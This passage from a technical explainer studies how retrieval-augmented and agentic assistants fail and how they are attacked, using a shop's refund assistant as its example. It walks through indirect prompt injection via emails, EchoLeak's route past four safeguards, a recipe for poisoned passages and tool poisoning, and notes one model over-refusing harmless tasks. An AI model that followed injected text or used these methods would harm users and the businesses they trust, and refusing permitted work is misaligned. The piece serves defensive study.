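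Developers often add that instruction to prevent confabulation, but it can make another failure worse. The shop is probably at greater risk than these tests suggest, because a model has no knowledge of a small shop's return period to contradict an old page.

Ranking newer documents higher reduced the problem by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate. Removing old facts from the store works better. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), ordinary RAG had access to both the old and the new value of a fact, such as a software setting, and gave the old value 15–40% of the time when it had to answer. A system that deleted the old value before the search gave that value at most 3% of the time. However, the deletion has to follow a definite rule, such as "a new version of this page replaces the last one". Variants that used similarity to work out which facts had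 been replaced still gave old values in 25–60% of cases.

For the shop, that means keeping one current policy page in the index and moving old versions elsewhere. Old emails that quote the 45-day rule are harder to clean up because no version number connects them to the policy.

### Long and distracting contexts

Researchers disagree about whether a long context is harmful in itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, unrelated essays in the middle, and the question at the end. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank space, although GPT-4o lost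 at most 8.5 percentage points on any of four tasks in that test.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) reached a different conclusion with a simpler task. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. One small model got 96–100% right when neutral text filled the context to 32,000 tokens, but 11–21% when the filler consisted of similar sentences about secret codes.

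Liu's explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its context. The evidence receives the share

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ(j) exp(s(j)))

where s is the score of the evidence and s(j) are the scores of everything else. If the evidence scores 10 and each of 1,000 filler tokens scores 0, the evidence gets 96% of the attention. Add one rival that also scores 10, and the share drops to 49%. In Liu's measurements, this share predicted errors far better than length did.

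Most of the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave the same river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97–100% without such a sentence and 25–52% with at least one. Nothing in the text marked the correct code, so a human reader could not have done well either. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether models can use dates to resolve a contradiction, but it reasonably approximates a document store that holds two undated return policies.

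The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu tested whether models of at most 3 billion parameters could look up a fact, while Du and colleagues mostly tested problem solving. Liu also found that blank space lowered a small model's score on multiple-choice questions from 59.1% to 36.0%. A reasonable reading is that a model can find one clear rule in a long context but may apply it less reliably there. Du and colleagues got a modest improvement, up to 4% for GPT-4o, by having the model recite the relevant passages first and then answer from that shorter text.

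### Citations that do not support the answer

Version B could print a link to the policy page under each draft so the employee can check the draft. The link helps only if the employee opens it and the page supports the sentence.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The share of working, relevant links stayed above 92%, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

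The method may understate accuracy because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counts a claim as unsupported if the judge, another language model, is uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites different figures from other tests. On one benchmark, results ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On another, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

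*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in the reports of three open-source research systems to their origin. In these systems, some agents search and summarize, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Cited sources supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed a citation in the three systems. In the best system, AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. Most of the orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and about 30% were statements that its input did not support.

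Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were faulty in 3.8% of cases, compared with 62% for its summaries of several pages. The researchers therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the summaries, which raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.7% in a larger sample. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information also raised the share by about five points. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the size of both improvements is uncertain. A simpler measure for a shop is to show the employee the exact sentence from the policy beside the draft.

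### Passages that the user may not see

A search can also return a passage that is accurate and current but confidential. Version B's store contains customers' emails. If a customer asks about a cracked kettle, another customer's email about the same problem will match closely, and the draft may include the other customer's address. Similarity search doesn't check who is asking, so if the harness searches with an account that can open every document, nothing else stops the passage from reaching the model.

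According to *Permit* (2026), developers often handle this by filtering the retrieved documents or removing sensitive fields from the answer. Filtering the documents is safer, because a model can paraphrase a secret in ways that a search for sensitive fields will miss. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that permission rules can hardly constrain a model's output once the text is in its context. The filter should run before the ranking. If the retriever picks five passages and the filter then removes four, the model may lack the passage it needs, and r falls.

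The shop also has to decide whose permissions the search should follow. The employee is allowed to read every customer's email, but the customer who receives the draft is not, so a filter based on the employee's account would allow the leak. The search should use only documents that both of them are allowed to see, plus any internal notes that the shop is willing to risk revealing in a draft.

Filters depend on correct labels. Every chunk has to inherit its document's permissions, and the index has to change when someone loses access. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, describes defences that remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels were randomly wrong. It also cites a confidentiality filter whose recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, fell to 74.35% when users asked about a project without naming it.

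Leaving the model to decide what each user may see is worse. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested whether models could follow role-based access rules when answering questions about a database. The models that leaked less data also refused legitimate requests, while those that answered more freely risked breaking the access rules.

### Generated text that returns to the store

Suppose version B drafts a reply with a false 60-day return period, the employee misses the error, and the shop saves the sent email in its document store. A month later another customer asks about returns. The retriever finds that email, and the next draft can cite it as a source for the confabulated return period. The shop has accidentally stored the kind of false document an attacker could plant on purpose, and each new reply that repeats the error adds another copy.

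Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) warn in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* that generated pages could also come to dominate web search results, leaving fewer independent sources. In simulations for *RAG Collapse* (2026), articles that a model had written disproportionately influenced it when it later retrieved them, and even one could have this effect. It is still unclear whether existing defences would prevent this in practice.

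Some retrievers prefer generated text, which would make the problem grow faster. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that paired human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured the machine-written versions on nearly every dataset. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without such examples gave mixed results, and one general-purpose model usually preferred human text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that keyword search also varies in whether it favours generated text.

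Training appears to cause retrievers to prefer LLM-generated text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared the same retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions and relevant passages. On a set of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever's score went from +19.9 to −25.5, where positive scores mean a preference for human text.

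The reason is less clear. Huang and colleagues point out that the relevant passages in MS MARCO, like generated text, tend to be more predictable to a language model, so a retriever could learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. But predictability correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores (between −0.033 and −0.021). Xion and Nejdl's test of predictability did little better than chance.

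These experiments compared passages with the same meaning, so they don't show how often a false generated passage would outrank a true one. The shop doesn't need to know this if it labels every reply the assistant drafts and excludes those replies from the search. The labelling has to start on the first day, because generated text is difficult to identify later.

### Where longer contexts and repeated search help

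If a shop's return policy is only a few pages long, the harness can put the whole current policy into every context and skip the search. For policy questions, r becomes 1, and the faults of splitting and ranking disappear. The context will still contain any outdated or contradictory rules in the policy itself. This approach suits a short policy much better than ten years of customer emails, which would bring in many competing statements and other people's data.

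In agentic search, the model reads the first results and decides what to look for next. This helps when it needs one document to find another. To answer "Is my kettle still under warranty?", the assistant may have to find the order, then the model number, then the manufacturer's terms. A single search for the customer's words would probably miss the manufacturer's terms.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that checks whether the retrieved context is sufficient and, if not, searches for what is missing. It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when three unrelated document collections were included. Google reports gains of up to 34% over ordinary RAG, though it is testing its own product. The sufficiency check has the weakness described above, because the product will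 stop searching when it finds a page that answers the question, even if that page is outdated.

Agents often stop too early on harder searches. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four large models with context windows of about 200,000 tokens or more. On a difficult web-search benchmark, GLM-4.7 gave up or offered a wrong answer it was unsure of in 58.2% of runs, usually long before its context was full. This happened more often as failed attempts accumulated in the context. Telling the model to keep searching lowered the rate only to 57.8%.

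Clearing or summarizing old search results worked better. The best method raised GLM-4.7's average accuracy over three benchmarks from 51.8% to 60.4%. Handing parts of the search to separate agents that returned only summaries raised Qwen3.5's average from 54.4% to 64.9%. On the difficult benchmark, that method also increased Qwen3.5's average number of tool calls from about 22 to 57. The extra searching may be worthwhile for a research question, but it is a lot for a simple one, such as whether a kettle is under warranty.

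## Retrieved text that carries an attacker's instructions or false facts

The outdated pages and old emails in version B's document store got there by accident, but anyone who can email the shop can also add text to the store on purpose. An attacker can use that text to try to make the model follow instructions, which is called indirect prompt injection, or use a false statement as a fact, which is called knowledge-base poisoning.

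### One email, two attacks

Suppose a stranger wants the shop's customers to type their card details into a fake refund page. An injected instruction could reach them through version B as follows:

1. The stranger emails the shop about a cracked kettle. One paragraph asks that replies about damaged goods include a link to a page the stranger controls.
2. The shop saves the email in its document store, as it does with all customer emails.
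3. Weeks later, another customer reports a cracked kettle. The stranger's email is on the same topic, so the retriever ranks it highly and the harness adds it to the context.
4. The model follows the paragraph as if the shop had written it, and adds the link to an otherwise correct draft.
5. The employee sees a polite reply with the right return period and one unfamiliar link. If the employee sends it, the customer may enter a card number on the fake page.

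The stranger never used the assistant and never contacted the victim.

The stranger could get the same draft without any instruction, by falsely stating in the email that the shop has moved its refund form to a new address. The model only has to rely on that statement, which is what developers want it to do with retrieved text. A defence that looks for instructions would find none in this email.

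*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone puts instructions in text, such as a web page, that another person's assistant later reads. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would be the person typing to the model. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, followed instructions on that page that were hidden from the user. The researchers also listed other routes, including emails, shared code, images and text that a victim copies and pastes. They compared processing retrieved text to running unknown code, and warned that an injection could spread between email assistants like a worm or persist in an assistant's memory.

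### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one such email could make Copilot send company data to an attacker, a flaw they called EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines the safeguards that failed.

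An ordinary work question to Copilot was enough to trigger the attack if the search returned part of the email. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email on many workplace topics, so that its chunks matched many different questions. The attack then crossed four boundaries.

| Boundary | Safeguard | Why it failed |
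|---|---|---|
| From the outside email into the context | A classifier that blocks injected instructions | The instructions read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI |
| From the email to the company's data | No effective separation, because both were in one context | The model followed the email's request for the most sensitive information it could find |
| From the model's output to the screen | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed an alternative way of writing links |
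| From the employee's browser to the internet | A list of sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch pages from other sites |

The attack put the stolen data in the web address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send the data out. The email also included an instruction to the reader not to refer to it, which kept Copilot from naming it as a source. The employee would probably have noticed at most a broken image.

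Ravia calls the crossing in the second row an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company made the model use data that the sender had no right to see. The failures in the last two rows were closer to ordinary web-security faults, and fixing either one would have stopped the automatic leak. Willison (2025) calls the underlying danger a "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison adds that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products, so EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click.

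Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. The agent's servers sent out the data, so monitoring on the victim's computer could miss it. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

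Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's fixes included options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Using these options restores the boundary in the second row, but Copilot loses any useful information those messages contain. The loss would be much greater for the shop, because nearly all of its customers' emails come from outside.

### Poisoning the document store

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a successful poisoning attack. The retriever must return the planted text for the target question, and the text must then lead the model to give the false answer. They built each planted text from two parts:

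P = S ⊕ I

Here ⊕ joins two pieces of text, S makes the result easy to retrieve, and I supports the false answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the target question as S, because it is almost identical to what the user will ask.

In the tests, the attack worked best when each planted text contained both the question and the false passage. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions answered from Wikipedia, these texts produced the false answer 97% of the time, with five planted per question in a store of 2.7 million passages. The question alone produced the false answer only 3% of the time, although the retriever returned nearly every copy. The false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever returned only about half of the copies. On two other sets of questions, texts with both parts succeeded 99% and 91% of the time.

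Those results come from older models in a setting that unusually favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned five, so the model often received only false text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when more of the retrieved passages are false than correct.

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 921 questions from the same source and planted one document for each question. Some documents stated only the false answer. Others, which Korn calls adversarial, began with the question and dismissed sources with the correct answer as outdated. The attack rates below cover only questions that each system answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the planted document.

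| System | Correct without an attack | Fooled by a plain false passage | Fooled by an adversarial passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG, which can search again | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate between agents with one passage each | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive model, which searches a large context with code | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Across all 921 questions, multiplying the rates for the two conditions roughly gives the attack's success rate. Ordinary RAG retrieved the plain passage for about 61.5% of questions and, when it did, gave the false answer 52.1% of the time. The product is 32%, close to the measured success rate of 32.8%. The adversarial passage was almost always retrieved, and its success rate was 83%.

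The plain passage also resembles an honest mistake in a document store, and it fooled ordinary RAG about half the time. More searching seems to help, but Korn can't say exactly why. The recursive model typically had about 2,600 passages to compare, so its advantage may come from the extra evidence, from its method or from both. Neither would help the shop much if only one page in its document store gives the return period.

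Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five single-document attacks on eight models. GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's answer in 29–91% of cases, depending on the attack and the questions, compared with 25–67% for the older GPT-4o. One attack reached a 99% success rate against GPT-5.2.

These figures probably overstate the danger, because the researchers counted every answer that contained the false claim, even those that rejected it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) scored 100 answers in two ways. Text matching found the false claim in 60 of them, but a second model classified only 35 as endorsing it and gave no clear verdict on another 9. Korn's stricter count excluded answers that also gave the correct answer, and the attack still succeeded against ordinary RAG 82% of the time.

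### Defences against false facts

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences. RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then takes a vote among the answers, which lowered the attack success rate to between 3% and 44%. AstuteRAG has the model compare the passages with what it learned in training. With this defence, attacks succeeded 4–12% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 31–77% of the time against GPT-5-mini.

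Both methods need a second source for the fact, either other honest passages or the model's training. The shop's return period may have neither. Unlike the defenders in these tests, however, the shop controls who writes its policy pages. It can answer policy questions only from pages that employees maintain, and treat customer emails only as evidence of what the customer wrote. The shop loses little by this, because a stranger's email is never the right source for the shop's own rules. An attacker would then have to get into an employee's account or persuade an employee to change a page.

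A defence can also create errors. Dahal and Xiong ran the same 100 questions with and without TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts. They first checked the answers by text matching, which indicated that TrustRAG removed the false claim from 20 answers and added it to 20 others. They then read those 40 answers and confirmed 16 of the improvements and 6 of the new errors. In the other 14 apparent errors, the model mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG helped, but counting only prevented attacks would leave out the 6 answers it made worse.

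In the same study, a detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one retrieved passage was false, but none when five were. It flags passages that stand out, and a false passage doesn't stand out when the others are false too.

### Tool descriptions and plugins

An application also takes in text from its suppliers. Suppose the shop adds another company's parcel-tracking tool, and the application puts the tool's description in the model's context with the others. If the supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, adds a sentence to the description telling the model to send the customer's full order history with every query, the model may do so. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

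The harness loads a poisoned tool description on every run, so the attacker doesn't need a retriever to select it, as they would with a poisoned email. The description can also affect how the model uses other tools, since all the descriptions share one context. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. They warn that some of the protocol's emerging safeguards depend on coordination between institutions that does not yet exist.

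The shop can review each tool's description before installing the tool, keep its own copy and review any change. This doesn't work for the tool's results, which are new every time. A parcel's status message could contain an injected instruction, just as an email could.

### Training, filters and markers

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) was an early paper on training models to resist injected instructions. Later researchers extended this work into a general "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by their source.

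Recent figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which adapted AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated email, banking, chat and travel tools, so that several agents shared each task. Each model was tested on 949 tasks with an injected instruction. CaMeL, in the last column, is a protective design for the software around the model.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, model alone | Successful attacks, with CaMeL |
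|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |

The two strongest models resisted nearly all the attacks, probably because of their training, though the test did not isolate its effect. Flash Lite's low rate may reflect limited ability rather than resistance, because it completed 28% of its ordinary tasks and may also fail at the attacker's. Caution can also make a model less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute Claude Fable 5's lower completion rate to frequent refusals of harmless tasks, perhaps because the model associated the test environment with attacks.

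GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable despite its result of zero, because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, while a real attacker can study a model and adjust the wording. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every frontier model included. Resistance to injected instructions also seems to offer little protection against false facts, since GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer in up to 91% of cases in the poisoning tests.

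Filters check or rewrite outside text before the main model reads it. They work with any model, but they have to recognize an attack, which is hard when it looks like a normal request to an employee, as the EchoLeak email did. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training these filters. In the shop's case, a filter that deletes anything resembling an instruction could also delete "please refund my kettle".

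Marking outside text takes fewer resources than CaMeL, as does repeating the user's task after that text. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite earlier AgentDojo results in which both methods gave much weaker protection than CaMeL.

Developers can also tell the model to be sceptical of retrieved text, but how well this works depends heavily on the model. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, one such set of instructions, InstructRAG, lowered poisoning success against GPT-5.2 from 40–99% to 13–37%. With the much smaller Mistral-7B, the DenialRAG attack still succeeded at least 84% of the time. On a small Llama model, Dahal and Xiong's warning about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61%.

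### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow injected text and to limit what can happen when it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes restricting an agent once it has read untrusted input, so that the input cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

CaMeL does this by dividing the work between two models and an interpreter. A planning model receives the trusted request and the tool descriptions, but none of the outside data, and writes a complete program for the task. A quarantined model reads the outside text and returns values, but can't call tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the planning model's program, records where each value came from and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy.

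CaMeL normally treats the user's request as trusted. The shop can't do that, because the user is a customer who may be dishonest, so the plan for version C would have to come from the shop's own rules. It might have three steps:

1. Look up the order in the customer's account.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether the customer's message reports damage.
3. If it does, and delivery was within 30 days, refund the recorded price to the card that paid.

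The customer's message can change the answer in step 2, but it can't add a second payment, raise the amount or choose another card.

In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL cut the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. But it also lowered the completion rate on a separate set of 112 professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to that of other agents, so the drop probably varies a lot with the task.

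Much of the difficulty arises because the planning model must write code to process tool results before seeing them, so developers have to document the format of every tool's output in advance. CaMeL also works less well when the steps come from outside text, as in the request "do everything on the attached list".

Planning is even harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote branches for situations the agent might encounter, such as a pop-up window. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents.

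Even a fixed plan can go wrong if false data selects the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. In the shop, a customer needs no technical skill to do much the same thing by lying about a cracked kettle. The plan limits the loss to the price of one kettle, and the shop can limit it further by asking for a photo or the return of the item.

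CaMeL can also fail when one protected agent passes work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained an injected instruction. A coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outside address. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in the main test worked this way.

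The proposed remedy sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. It stopped every attack in the test but lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

Poisoned tool descriptions remain a problem because the planning model receives them as trusted text. False facts also remain a problem, because the interpreter records that a return period came from an email but can't check whether the period is right. A policy could block the use of that value, but the shop would again have to decide in advance which sources it trusts for which facts.

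### Can better models solve the problem?

The argument for relying on the model itself to resist attacks depends on results like GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so CaMeL could add no measurable protection in that test. If later models resist adaptive attacks equally well, developers may see little reason to accept the loss of usefulness that comes with CaMeL.

Supporters of architectural defences reply that a low rate of successful attacks is not a guarantee. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that current models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to provide reliable guarantees as long as both they and their defences depend on these models.

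Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Zero successes in 949 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 500 emails, at almost no cost, would have an 87% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice an attacker learns from failures and a defender may notice the emails. Even so, a rate that looks excellent on a benchmark may not be good enough for a payment tool.

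The argument for architectural defenses is stronger when a mistake would do serious damage and the steps are known in advance. These defenses can guarantee limits on the agent's actions, but not that the information behind those actions is true. Version B calls no payment tool, and its main risk is a misleading draft. Preventing harm from such a draft still depends on the model, on control over its sources and on the employee who reads it.

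As models improve, the architectural approach may also reduce their usefulness less, since the strongest models lost the least under CaMeL. The approach already suits refunds, because nearly all of them follow the same few steps. An assistant that handles any customer request would lose much more usefulness.

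## Errors and unintended actions in multi-step workflows

Version C of the refund assistant takes several steps to issue a payment, and no employee reviews its work before the money is sent. A mistake in an early step can carry through the later ones and cause a wrong payment, even if every stored document is correct and nobody is attacking the shop.

### How an early error becomes a premise

The agent loop runs until the model writes a final reply or the harness reaches a limit on turns, time or cost. The result of every tool call stays in the context for later turns, but nothing there distinguishes checked facts from results that depend on the model's earlier choices.

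Suppose a customer has two recent orders, a $60 kettle and a $240 coffee machine, and reports a cracked kettle without giving an order number.

1. The model requests the customer's latest order, which is the coffee machine.
2. The order database returns the price, $240, and the delivery date, 12 days ago.
3. The model applies the 30-day rule and requests a refund of $240.
4. The payment tool pays and returns a confirmation.
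5. The model tells the customer that $240 is on its way.

Only step 1 is wrong. The later steps are correct for a damaged coffee machine, so the harness could check the date, the amount and the form of every tool call without finding an error. To catch the error, it would have to compare the item in the order with the item in the customer's message before step 4.

### The arithmetic of many steps

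Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the task. The probabilities then multiply:

P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 50, the result is 0.61. An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right would fail almost 40% of its 50-step tasks. If checks catch and repair a share c of the errors, the failure rate per step falls to (1 − p)(1 − c), and

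P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

With c = 0.8, the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the success rate rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or 0.90.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the simple formula to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a workflow has a one-half chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show in a test of single answers, but it allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

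The formula predicts a real agent's success rate poorly, partly because errors cluster. If nine runs in ten have no errors, but in the tenth a missing policy page makes each step fail 10% of the time, the average accuracy per step is still 99%. The success rate over 50 steps is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.90, compared with the formula's 0.61. Agents also recover from some mistakes. If the model mistypes an order number, the database returns an error and the model can try again.

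Steps also differ in how much damage an error can do. A clumsy sentence in the final reply does the shop little harm, while choosing the wrong order can cost it $180. Errors also don't compound across separate tasks. If the shop processes 50 separate refunds, an error in one doesn't affect the other 49. If 99% of refunds are right, the shop should expect one wrong payment in a hundred, rather than a 39% chance that a whole batch is worthless.

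### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant as a task gets longer. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had kept an error-free total in fewer than half of its runs.

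The growing context explained part of the decline. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. They call this self-conditioning and attribute it to how models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which makes another mistake likely when the record is full of them.

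Even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse as the researchers added errors to the history, although they were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history. Prompting models to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context helped. The shop can't remove every earlier turn, because version C needs the order record to make the payment, but the harness could drop failed attempts and keep the confirmed results.

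Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested in this mode showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

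That rate is impressive, but the task was keeping a running total, which has one right answer and involves no tools that can time out. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including a simulated web shop. Past failures seem to affect some 2026 models as well, since Xia and colleagues found that search agents gave up more often as failed attempts accumulated in their context.

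Agents have nevertheless become faster and more reliable on long tasks. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A total score doesn't show whether failures came from many small slips or from one misunderstanding at the start, and a developer would need different remedies for the two.

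### Excessive agency

An agent has excessive agency if it has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. OWASP lists this among the main risks for language-model applications. Excessive agency increases the damage that one error can do, without making the model err more often.

| | What refunds require | What the shop might grant | What one error could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
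| Tools | Refunding a recorded payment | A general payment tool | Send money to any account |
| Permissions | Reading one customer's orders | Reading and editing the whole order database | Change or delete other customers' orders |
| Autonomy | Paying small, clear claims alone | Paying any amount, any number of times | Repeat a wrong refund all night |

Granting excess permissions usually saves somebody work. A payment company's standard tool may come with every function switched on, and one database account with full access is quicker to set up than three narrow ones. In ordinary software, unused permissions often stay harmless for years because the program contains no code that uses them. But a model can choose any tool whose description is in its context, so it can use permissions that nobody meant it to use.

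Limits on single actions can miss harmful combinations. If version C may refund up to $100 without approval, it could pay three separate $80 refunds for one broken item. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that most permission systems have this weakness because they judge each request by itself. Tallam's design tracks the whole session, so an agent that has read confidential material can lose the right to send anything outside the company. The shop could apply the same idea by adding up all refunds for an order before allowing another.

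### The confused deputy

Even without excess permissions, version C needs considerable authority to do its job. As David C warned, it can still become a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept statistics. The compiler also let users choose where to save their debugging output. One user, who had no right to change the billing file in that directory, gave that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

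A customer could confuse version C in much the same way. The assistant serves all customers, so its database account can read all their orders. Suppose a customer writes that his sister's kettle, order 4418, arrived cracked, and asks for the refund to go to his own card. The model looks up the order and requests the payment. The database and the payment tool accept these requests because the assistant is allowed to make them. The message contains no hidden instruction, and the customer might be honest.

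The harness already has the logged-in customer's number, so it can add that number to every database query, regardless of what the model requests. The payment tool can be restricted to sending refunds to the card that paid. Telling the model to check who owns each order would leave the decision to the component that made the mistake.

Tallam proposes a general rule. An agent should have only the authority shared by everyone in the chain that led to its action:

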